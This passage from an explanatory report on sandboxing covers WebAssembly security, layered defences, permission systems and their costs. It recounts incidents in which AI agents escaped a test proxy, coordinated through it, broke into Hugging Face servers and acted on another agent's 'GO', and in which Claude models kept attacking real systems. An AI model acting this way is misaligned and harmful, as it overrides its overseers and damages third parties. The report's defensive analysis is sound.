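| 2026, to mid-November | 65 | 6.1 |

The 2026 figure is about twice the total for the previous five years, or ten times the yearly average, because people looked much harder for flaws. Many of the flaws were old, and the Bytecode Alliance found that language models were good at uncovering such flaws. A count of published flaws depends on both how many exist and how hard people look for them, so the increase doesn't mean that Wasmtime became ten times less secure in a year.

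An engine with only two published advisories might be excellent, or nobody might have searched it for flaws. For a host choosing between engines, a long list of flaws that the developers found and fixed themselves can therefore be a better sign than a short list with no account of any search.

Fixing flaws reduces the number that remain only if new code does not add them faster, and the evidence on this is mixed so far. Of the 42 Wasmtime flaws dated October 2 to November 13, 23 were only a few months old, because they existed only in version 46 or later, which came out in mid-2026. A host that does not need the newest features can avoid many such flaws by turning those features off or using an older supported version. But older versions have risks too, as shown by the October flaw that survived in version 36.

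One way to estimate how many flaws remain comes from counting wild animals. Suppose two teams search the same code independently. The first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same. The estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if they use the same language model. The ARM64 flaw that the April search missed may have been harder to find.

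Attackers can use the same models, which changes how much warning developers can safely give. Wasmtime's developers had usually announced a security release three days ahead, without describing the flaw. On April 6, Crichton (2026) announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* that the most serious flaw to be fixed was critical. The next month, Schneidereit (2026) asked the other developers in *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?* whether this practice still served users. Crichton favoured dropping it, since an announcement could prompt anyone watching to use a language model to find the flaw before the fix was out. The developers discussed privately warning a list of organizations that run Wasmtime in real services, instead of warning the public. They announced the May 21 release one day ahead.

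A fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A host's safety therefore depends on how fast it updates. Between April 9 and December 4, the supported version 36 went from 36.0.7 to 36.0.24, an average of one update every two weeks. A host that updated only twice a year would have spent months exposed to published flaws.

### How much does a second layer help?

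Since any single sandbox may have an undiscovered flaw, engineers often put one inside another. Suppose a host runs a WebAssembly engine inside a container, and each layer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Two mediocre barriers would then be as good as one excellent barrier.

The layers are rarely independent, though. The engine and the container both rely on the operating system's kernel, so a flaw there could defeat both. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's risk comes from the kernel. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a kernel flaw that defeats both layers, and a further 0.9 percent chance for each layer that its own code fails. The chance of losing both is then about

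0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

or 1 in 925. This is almost 11 times the figure for independent layers, and the kernel accounts for more than 90 percent of it. Making the engine perfect would hardly help, because the 0.1 percent would remain.

Replacing the container with a small virtual machine gives the guest a separate kernel and removes most of this shared risk. The two layers still share a processor, so a hardware flaw such as Spectre may let the guest read data through both. Using a separate computer removes that risk too, but both layers can still fail if the same person misconfigures both machines.

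A skilled attacker also links the layers, even if they have no parts in common. Suppose that 1 attacker in 50 is highly skilled and breaks any given layer half the time, while the other 49 never succeed. Each layer then fails against 1 percent of attackers. The chance that an attacker breaks both is

1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/200.

That is 50 times the figure for independent layers. Whoever has broken the first layer is probably one of the skilled attackers, so their chance of breaking the second is much higher than 1 percent. An AI system that is good at finding flaws has the same effect, since its owner can use it on the engine and then on the kernel.

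Two of the April flaws show that a second layer of protection can still make a large difference. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, an entry in the Julia language's security database, notes that the critical Cranelift flaw did not affect hosts that kept Wasmtime's default Spectre protections on, although these were not added to catch compiler mistakes. The other flaw let a guest make the host write outside the guest's memory. According to stack.watch, if the host kept the address space that Wasmtime reserves by default, such a write would hit inaccessible memory and crash the host. On hosts that had reduced this reserve, it could have corrupted the host's data or another guest's.

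In both cases the second layer was part of the same engine as the first, so the two were far from independent, but the second still worked because it relied on different checks. Operators who had turned off a default to gain speed or save memory lost that protection, probably without knowing that nothing else separated the guest from the host.

A second layer also gives the host time to update. When developers publish a flaw in the engine, the virtual machine around it only has to contain attacks until the host installs the fix, which might take a day. To escape, an attacker would need a working exploit for the virtual machine within that day. A host that never updates loses this advantage, because an attacker can wait for a flaw in each layer and combine them.

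The outer layer protects most when it contains only data the guest is already allowed to read. If the virtual machine holds only the invoices, a guest that escapes from the engine would still have to escape from the virtual machine to reach the payroll.

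## What harm can a program do with the authority it was given?

A second sandbox helps only against a guest program that tries to break out. Neither sandbox stops a guest from doing harm with its permissions, because even a perfect sandbox allows whatever the host has permitted.

Hosts are also giving programs more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk of running an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with the agent's abilities and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that level of access is now routine. If failures become half as likely but each does three times the damage, the expected damage still rises by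 half.

### A permitted service that reaches too far

Suppose the invoice program needs exchange rates, and the host lets it connect only to a service on the firm's network that supplies them. If that service fetches rates from any web address it receives, the guest can use it to contact any computer on the internet. The guest's authority therefore includes everything it can get the service to do.

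Something similar happened on a much larger scale in 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents ran in containers that were supposed to have no internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI connected them to a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from the internet and passes them on. OpenAI ran the proxy itself, partly to reduce the agents' direct contact with the outside.

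OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what followed:

- On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on the proxy asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the proxy into a message board.
- By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet.
- On June 26, agents used another flaw to become administrators of the proxy.
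- On July 4, heavy use by the agents made the proxy unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet through the proxy again and found another way to exchange messages on it.
- Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material about their test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
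- On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and two days later it disclosed its part in the incident.

The agents could communicate through the message board without exploiting any flaw, because the authority they had been given allowed it. OpenAI wanted them to download packages, but the credentials they shared also let them store files on the proxy. Nobody had meant this as a way for agents to communicate.

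Reaching the internet did require exploiting flaws, and those flaws mattered because the proxy had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on July 9. When one of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the proxy instead, the one service that OpenAI had deliberately let through those controls. This made the proxy a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

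The agents were mostly trying to finish their assignments. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the July break-in. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and many agents already had the answer the test required but continued because they expected a stricter grader than the one OpenAI used.

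A permission can also be too broad inside a service that works correctly. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI says that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and that the agent's authority should also be limited once it gets there. Permission to reach a web address can be too broad in the same way, since one address may serve many customers. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic once overlooked a way to send data out of its sandbox through the company's own file service.

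### A boundary that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations.

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. A partner company, Irregular, provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

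| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed a harmful package it had published, including a security company's scanner | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

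Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. That rate depends on how many machines had an open connection and how hard each exercise was, so it isn't the chance that a model will misbehave when it finds one. How long the incidents went unnoticed is more informative. The earliest happened in April, Anthropic didn't find the incidents until late July, and the two organizations it had managed to contact had not detected anything.

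This could have happened without a sandbox failure, because a correct sandbox would also have enforced the wrong settings. The statement that there was no internet access appeared only in the prompt, and it made matters worse by leading the models to treat real targets as imaginary. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the mistake. The bookkeeper's host could check its own settings by running a harmless program in the invoice sandbox that tries to open a connection, which should fail if the settings are right.

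### Trusted programs that act on the guest's files

A guest's files remain after the guest has stopped, and other programs may act on them. Suppose the invoice program writes its summary as a spreadsheet containing a macro, a small program that spreadsheet software can run. If the bookkeeper opens the file and the macro runs, it may run outside the sandbox with the bookkeeper's access, even though the guest only wrote the one file it was permitted to write.

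AI coding assistants have this problem on a larger scale, because they write into folders that a programmer's other tools use all day. The security company Pillar Security published a series of seven reports on it in July 2026. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, summarizes the pattern as an agent that never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. These trusted programs included code editors, which may run certain project files automatically. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, also notes that most escapes in a series of seven didn't break the sandbox.

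The proofs of confinement described earlier cover only the guest's own actions, so whoever sets up the host also has to work out which programs will read each file the guest can write, and what they will do with it. For the invoice job, the host could accept only plain text and numbers from the guest and build the spreadsheet itself. A coding assistant can't be restricted so easily, since its job is to write programs that somebody will run. The host can still give it a separate copy of the project and require a person to approve changes to any file that other tools run automatically.

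### Permission that outlasts its purpose

A program may need a permission when the host grants it but no longer need it an hour later. If the invoice program needs last year's invoices to settle one disputed bill, it should lose access to them once the dispute is settled. Most systems, however, give an agent all its permissions for the whole task.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents a system called PORTICO that withdraws such permissions automatically. In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to add a setting to one file and carry the change over to a second:

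1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file and its tests. The task's written rules list the second file as available on request.
2. The agent asks to read some packaging notes. The rules never mention them, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO creates temporary handles for reading and changing it.
4. The agent makes the change and the tests pass. PORTICO treats this as the end of the subtask and cancels the handles.
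5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens.

Let *c* be the first step after the subtask ends, and *V*ₜ the set of capabilities the agent can use at step *t*. For a temporary capability α, PORTICO enforces

α ∉ *V*ₜ for every *t* ≥ *c*.

The agent can't extend a permission by explaining why it still needs it. A new handle requires an event that the agent doesn't control, such as a person's approval or the start of a new subtask. This improves on Redell's forwarding object, which someone has to remember to switch off.

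Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended and, in a separate check, all six attempted writes. The other system allowed every attempt in both tests.

The two systems differed only in whether permissions expired, so the results show that the expiry mechanism works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice. The results also depend on someone writing good rules for each task and on every action passing through PORTICO.

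In a further test, the interface displayed every action the agent might propose instead of only the relevant ones. PORTICO still prevented all forbidden effects, but it had to block 84 proposals instead of 67. Hiding irrelevant actions therefore saves some work, even if it isn't needed for safety.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois made a related criticism, reported in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He thought OpenAI had relied on a single assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as it goes on, so Alabi thought each new ability should prompt a new decision about which tools the model may use and whether it should continue.

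### A name that leads to a different file

Permissions can also go wrong when the host approves a name but something else decides what that name refers to. Commey found this gap behind many of the attacks on coding agents disclosed in 2025 and 2026. In six coding assistants, for example, the approval window showed the name of a link instead of the file it led to, so a user could approve what looked like a change to a project file while the assistant changed a file elsewhere on the computer.

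A command's name may not reveal what its options make it do, and a rule that protects a folder by name may miss another folder that other tools treat the same way. A person's approval can also permit something they didn't mean to approve, if the file changes between the approval and the action or if the agent uses the same approval twice.

An object-capability system largely avoids the problem because a capability both identifies an object and permits its use. Ordinary developer tools refer to objects by name, so Commey built a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) that adds this property from outside the tools. The agent runs in a sandbox that cannot read the project or open a network connection. It requests everything it needs from a trusted program called the broker. The broker determines which file, program or address the request refers to, applies the rules to that object, and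 checks at the moment of use that the object is still the same one. If a person has to approve the request, the approval covers only one use of that object by that agent.

Commey tested a version for macOS against 74 attacks. After each attack, a separate check determined whether the attacker had achieved the goal, regardless of what the broker reported.

| Protection | Successful attacks out of 74 |
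|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list plus the usual kind of sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC also held 14 of the attacks for a person to review, so those stay contained only if the reviewer refuses them. Both successful attacks hid a secret in messages to an address the agent was allowed to contact. ZTAC isn't designed to prevent this kind of leak, which resembles the leaks that TACIT's types are meant to stop, where two permitted actions are combined.

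The system completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, although ten of the attacks reproduced publicly disclosed incidents. Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC itself while building the tests and reviewing the code. Seven were gaps between names and objects, the same mistake the paper is about, so programmers who have never heard of it probably make it often.

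### A false answer that people act on

In the remaining kind of harm, the program uses only the access it is expected to use. The invoice program has to write a total, and the sandbox can't distinguish a correct total from a wrong one, because writing "$60,000" and writing "$66,000" are the same operation on the same file. To reject the wrong number, the host would already need the right one, which would make the program unnecessary.

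The bookkeeper can still make a false answer easier to catch by requiring the program to list the supplier, amount and account number for each of the 40 invoices, as well as the total. A few lines of trusted code can then add up the listed amounts and compare the account numbers with the firm's existing records. A false total passes this check only if an entry in the list is also false, and a changed account number won't match the records.

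The bookkeeper could check some of the 40 entries by hand against the original invoices. If one entry is false, checking five at random gives a 5/40, or 12.5 percent, chance of finding it. If ten are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 78 percent. Spot checks are therefore more likely to catch a program that makes many errors than one that changes a single large payment. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a single false entry, the bookkeeper would have to check 36 of the 40. It makes more sense to check the largest invoices first, since a false entry there can do the most damage.

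A second program, written separately, could also do the job so that the two results can be compared. Agreement is reassuring only if the programs wouldn't make the same mistake, and two programs from the same AI system might do so. For example, a misleading sentence in an invoice could influence both.

The output can also be a request for permission. ZTAC shows the reviewer the agent's own explanation of each request, and Commey's guarantees don't cover a reviewer who approves something harmful because the explanation was persuasive. AI systems can be misled in this way too. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it had been authorized. The message contained no credential and gave the agent no new access.

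### Poor engineering or a limit of sandboxing?

People disagree about what these incidents show. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes a clash between the two fields over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe.

Several security specialists blame poor engineering. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who argued the day after OpenAI's disclosure that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped this way, and that the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. In a blog post, Alderson calls OpenAI's sandboxing lax and its list of permitted addresses far too broad, but allows that the company may yet have an explanation. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, thinks the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Anthropic also describes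 its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend.

Others think ordinary sandboxes can no longer contain the most capable agents. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough. Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that the security industry is looking for further ways to control agents, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for systems with "limits we can test".

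Many AI safety researchers think the main failure lies in the models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that these researchers largely see a crisis of alignment and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between this view and the security specialists'. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that are almost inevitable in complicated, closely connected systems.

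At the end of September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tried to weigh both sides of the argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He is scathing about OpenAI's response. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but OpenAI did nothing until the proxy crashed in July. It then rebuilt the proxy without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

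Green also raises a problem that stronger isolation of each agent would not solve. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left each other instructions in shared storage, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal AI assistants similarly exchange text through email and shared documents. Green calls these "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next, and a sandbox that allows an assistant to read and send email permits each step of that spread.

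The evidence supports part of each position. Anthropic's incidents are almost no evidence of whether a sandbox can hold a capable agent, because there was no working barrier to the internet. At OpenAI, shared credentials, write access and ignored warnings were avoidable mistakes. On June 27, staff who traced an alert to the agents' activity decided the test did not need to stop. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, and the agents still found previously unknown flaws in the proxy, including after OpenAI repaired it. Better engineering would have removed the easy routes, but it is less clear that anyone could have made such a large, general-purpose service safe to expose to those agents. That is a reason to expose something smaller.

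### What a narrower grant would have changed

*17,600 Actions*, an analysis by Docker, which sells sandboxes, recommends separating read permission from write permission, limiting each credential to one operation, and making write access easy to withdraw. At OpenAI, read-only credentials would have stopped the first message board, which depended entirely on permitted writes. They might not have stopped agents from exploiting the June 26 flaw, which let them turn ordinary credentials into an administrator's.

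A stronger measure would have been to copy a fixed set of packages onto a server with no internet connection. An agent that took over this server could not have used it to reach the internet. But the agents could have used only packages chosen in advance, so some tasks would have failed because a package they needed was missing.

Credentials can often stay outside the sandbox. Willison describes systems that give the guest a meaningless placeholder instead of a real access key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key when the guest contacts an approved address. The guest can use the key but can't copy it into a summary or send it to a stranger, which removes much of the danger of keys that are ordinary data. The guest can still do anything the key permits at the approved address.

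None of these measures would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the intended grant was already narrow but nobody had put it into effect. They also would not make the invoice total correct. Asking a person to confirm every action isn't a general solution either. Docker warns that people who have to approve too much eventually stop paying attention.

OpenAI announced its first changes in August. It is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself. It is also investing in automation that uses its own models to continuously test these barriers against simulated attacks. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a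 day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, an agent used another permitted service, DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model, as Green notes. Stopping a run can't undo what an agent has already done, and someone has to order it in time. In the Hugging Face incident, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

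## What does containment cost in speed, labour and finished tasks?

Narrower permissions would have stopped some of what OpenAI's agents did, but also some legitimate work. Containment also makes programs run more slowly, prevents some software from running at all, and requires somebody to decide what each program may do.

### How much slower do programs run in WebAssembly?

Early tests compared WebAssembly with native code, which a compiler produces directly for one type of processor. The results were encouraging, partly because the test programs were small. By 2019, 13 of 24 short scientific calculations ran within 10 percent of native speed. In *Not So Fast*, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested 15 larger programs, including file compressors and video encoders. These took an average of 45 percent longer than native code in Firefox and 55 percent longer in Chrome. The slowest took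 2.5 times as long as its native version.

Some of this slowdown came from the sandbox's safety checks, which add instructions. The browsers' compilers also made poor use of registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, so programs in Chrome read from memory about twice as often as native ones. Better compilers can fix the register problem but can't remove every check.

More recent tests show steady improvement. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026) compared engines from three successive years using the same cryptographic library. In Wasmtime, the library took 2.67 times as long as native code in 2024, 2.54 times in 2025 and 2.41 times in 2026. New WebAssembly instructions for arithmetic on large numbers cut the 2026 figure to 1.46, a much bigger gain than two years of engine improvements. The choice of engine made an even bigger difference, since the library took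 about eight times as long in Node, a popular program for running JavaScript on servers.

A slowdown relative to native code isn't always the sandbox's fault. Yamawaki and Okabe (2026), in *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD*, measured how fast a program in Wasmtime could receive encrypted data. The fastest native program was 3.74 times as fast, and they divided this gap into three parts:

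3.74 ≈ 1.28 × 1.59 × 1.84.

Running the same code outside the sandbox made it 1.28 times as fast. Using processor and operating-system features that WebAssembly programs can't reach gave a further factor of 1.59, and the remaining factor of 1.84 came almost entirely from a better cryptographic library. The first factor understates the sandbox's overhead because something other than the processor was limiting the native program. The sandboxed version used 1.67 times as much processor time. With AES, the total gap rose to a factor of 9.19, because many processors have special instructions for that cipher and WebAssembly doesn't.

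Speed also depends on the guest's language. Serrano and Findler (2025), in *A Snapshot of the Performance of Wasm Backends for Managed Languages*, tested languages that manage memory automatically, such as Dart, Haskell and Ruby. The best WebAssembly versions took about 1.4 times as long as native ones, and the worst took more than eight times as long. Programs that mostly move data can also slow down. *Lumos* (2025) found that compiled WebAssembly had up to twice the input and output overhead of containers.

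A one-second job in the invoice program might take two or three seconds, which the bookkeeper would hardly notice. A company that kept 100 servers busy with cryptography would need about 141 more to do the same work at Wasmtime's 2026 speed without the new instructions. Defences against timing leaks can slow programs further.

### Starting a sandbox hundreds of times

An AI agent often runs many short commands, so the time it takes to start a sandbox can matter more than how fast programs run inside it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that starts quickly because it runs ordinary Linux programs under restrictions built into the kernel. The host lists the files and network connections a command may use, and the kernel enforces most of these limits directly. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact.

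Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command. Wang and Zheng give typical start times of about 100 milliseconds for the small virtual machine Firecracker and 300 for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. An agent that runs 200 commands would wait a total of one second with Sandlock, and a minute with Docker if each command started a new container.

Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast in Sandlock as without it. Small network messages that had to pass through the supervisor took 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20. An agent's user would not notice the delay, because a call to an AI model usually takes at least a tenth of a second. These are the developers' own preliminary figures, from one computer.

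Sandlock is fast partly because the sandboxed program shares the host's kernel, as in a container. Because of this sharing, Wang and Zheng still recommend a small virtual machine for a service that runs hostile programs from many customers.

### Software that will not run

A sandbox can also lack something that a program needs. Willison wanted to run Python inside a server application. Pyodide, which brings Python to WebAssembly, was the obvious choice, but its developers supported it only in browsers and Node, according to the latest advice Willison could find. Willison instead used MicroPython, a version for very small computers that includes only a small part of Python's standard library. It also lost all its variables after each piece of code, until an AI system built a way to keep it running between pieces. Willison calls the result an alpha release and doesn't recommend it to anyone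 unwilling to take a significant risk.

Three kinds of missing support cause most of these problems:

- **Threads** let parts of a program run at the same time. Python's *Update docs for wasm32-emscripten and -wasi platforms*, from 2022, marks the standard threading module as unavailable on WebAssembly. A program that processes ten files at once may have to process them one by one.
- **Packages** often include machine code for a particular processor and operating system. A WebAssembly engine can't run that code, so somebody has to compile the package again and sometimes rewrite parts of it.
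- **System calls** are requests to the operating system, for example to start another program or open a network connection. The Python notice also covers the modules for both of these.

WASI has since added network connections, but existing software may still need changes to use them. The networking library that Yamawaki and Okabe chose would not compile for WASI 0.3 in its usual form. They had to replace the cryptographic library and write a new loop for sending and receiving data. Memory can also be a problem, as two programs that Jangda and colleagues wanted to test needed more than the 4 GB WebAssembly then allowed. Engines that support 64-bit addresses no longer have that limit.

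Confining ordinary Linux programs avoids most of this. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified Python, Node and common build and test tools in Sandlock, though they had to grant access to some temporary folders. They haven't yet tested less common tools systematically.

Some tasks need a full virtual machine, with its own kernel and a complete set of system software. Examples include testing changes to an operating system, installing system services, and running a whole application with its database and browser. According to a conference page from Anthropic (2026), the coding company Cursor gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine so the agents can open browsers and test their own changes.

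A virtual machine can also be the right choice when most users can't judge whether a command is safe. For this reason, Anthropic originally ran its office assistant, Claude Cowork, entirely inside one. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the assistant was unusable and couldn't help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation outside and kept code execution inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the assistant.

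### How prompts train people to approve

Instead of planning permissions in advance, a host can ask the user to approve each action a program attempts, but the user then has to make decisions over and over. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading is right 999 times, and each approval lets the work continue. Reading carefully takes time and almost never reveals a problem, so people gradually stop doing it, which security engineers call approval fatigue.

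In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93 percent of the requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that people were careless. But Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted its work more often.

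A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent can act freely inside it and needs to ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. At that rate, a programmer who used to get 100 prompts a day and took 30 seconds to read each one properly would spend 8 minutes a day on them instead of 50.

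Cursor reports a smaller effect. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that the remaining requests were mostly for internet access. Each company measured its own product, and the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Both figures also count interruptions rather than harm, and a sandbox with overly broad permissions would reduce prompts even further.

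Letting an AI system approve the safer actions also reduces prompts. Anthropic says its version catches about 83 percent of cases where the agent does more than the user wanted. The other roughly 17 percent go ahead, so the sandbox still has to limit what the agent can do.

### Polaris and permission without a prompt

Polaris, a research system from Hewlett-Packard, avoided many prompts by treating the user's ordinary actions as permission. It let people run most Windows XP applications with only the access they needed (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, *Polaris*, 2006).

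When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris started Excel in a restricted account that couldn't read the user's other documents. It copied the spreadsheet into a folder the account could use, and a separate program copied any changes back to the original. If the user later clicked "Open", Polaris displayed its own file window and gave Excel access to whatever file the user selected. The user had to choose a file anyway, so granting permission took no extra work.

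Polaris applies the capability principle that naming a resource and granting access to it should be a single act. About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard used the first test version, and most barely noticed it. One executive used it for several days before the researchers told him or her that they had installed it. But some software, including many games, didn't work with Polaris. The test versions also didn't restrict network access, so a virus could still have sent the open document to a stranger.

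The same approach would also work for the invoice job. The bookkeeper could drag the invoice folder onto the launcher and choose where to save the summary. Those two actions would give the program exactly the access it needs, and the bookkeeper wouldn't have to answer a question about file permissions.

Granting access through the user's choice of files works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own files. If a programmer asks an agent to "fix the login page", the request doesn't identify the files, programs or websites the agent will need. The programmer can point to the project folder, but a person or another program still has to make the finer decisions about access.

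### When the useful permission is the dangerous one

Better engines and interfaces can reduce the overheads described so far. Lost tasks are harder to avoid when the permission a program needs to do its job also lets it do harm.

Lovell (2026), in *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox*, gives the example of an agent that plans a wedding. It has to read contracts and guests' replies, and it has to email suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but a guest could hide instructions in a reply and get the agent to email a supplier about changes that the couple never approved. Lovell cites a rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of these three things:

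- access to sensitive data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

The invoice program reads private financial data from files that suppliers wrote, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't also be able to send email or make payments. The bookkeeper can make the payments by hand, but that is one of the most time-consuming parts of the job. Such restrictions are part of the reason CaMeL and similar systems have lower task scores.

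Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such a task into a stage that reads untrusted text without a network connection and a stage that has a connection but never receives that text. Sandlock enforces the split but can't determine whether the split task can still succeed. Information passed between the stages can also carry instructions or secrets.

### Three jobs compared

Suppose the bookkeeper first wants the monthly payments on a loan. The program needs only the amount, the interest rate and the length of the loan, and it returns a list of numbers. The host can run it without access to files or the network and stop it after a second. Lovell describes an interpreter that suits this kind of job because it starts with only the programming language, and the host adds any other functions one at a time. The sandbox adds almost no delay or work here, since the program needs no packages and the bookkeeper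 has nothing to approve.

The invoice summary needs one folder and one output file. If some invoices are scanned images, it may also need text-recognition software that doesn't run in WebAssembly. The host could then use a virtual machine that contains only the invoices and the software. This makes the environment larger but doesn't give the program access to more of the firm's data. If the program needs exchange rates, the host can download them beforehand and supply them as a file, so the program doesn't need a network connection.

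Suppose a programmer at the firm asks a coding agent to add PDF export to its invoicing software. The agent has to read and change the project, run other programs, and install a package from the internet. By default, the code editor Zed prevents its agent's terminal from writing outside the project or using the network. With those limits, the agent can edit the code but can't download the package.

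Allowing the download creates a new risk. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can alter its code. Anthropic found with its own file service that even a list of approved addresses can allow too much. The company now thinks of approving an address as granting a capability, and has added a check that accepts only requests carrying the access token issued to the agent's own virtual machine.

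The programmer could divide the job into two stages. The first would download packages but have no access to the firm's code. The second would have the code and the packages but no network connection. This works if the programmer knows in advance which packages the job requires. If the agent chooses them after reading the code, its choices can carry information out. Choosing one of 1,000 packages can convey up to

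log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits,

so 26 requests could reveal a 256-bit key to somebody who could see them all. A fixed set of approved packages, like the one that could have kept OpenAI's agents offline, would prevent this, but somebody at the firm would have to maintain it.

| | Loan calculation | Invoice summary | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Three numbers | One folder | The project and its packages |
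| What it can change | Nothing | One file | The project |
| Network access | None | None | A package server |
| Suitable environment | WebAssembly or an object-capability language | The same, or a virtual machine for software that needs one | A confined Linux process or a virtual machine |
| What a person decides | Time limit | Which folder and file | Which packages and addresses, and whether to accept the changes |
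| Worst result if the limits hold | A wrong answer | A false account number that somebody pays | Leaked code, or harmful code that the firm later runs |

Reviewing the agent's changes properly takes time, and the firm may have used an agent to save that time in the first place.

### Can better models remove these costs?

AI systems can reduce compatibility problems because they can write code for whatever environment the host provides. TACIT's tests showed that models can sometimes do as well in typed Scala as with ordinary tools, though LACUNA's results were worse. Willison's AI-built interpreter shows that models can also help move existing software into a sandbox.

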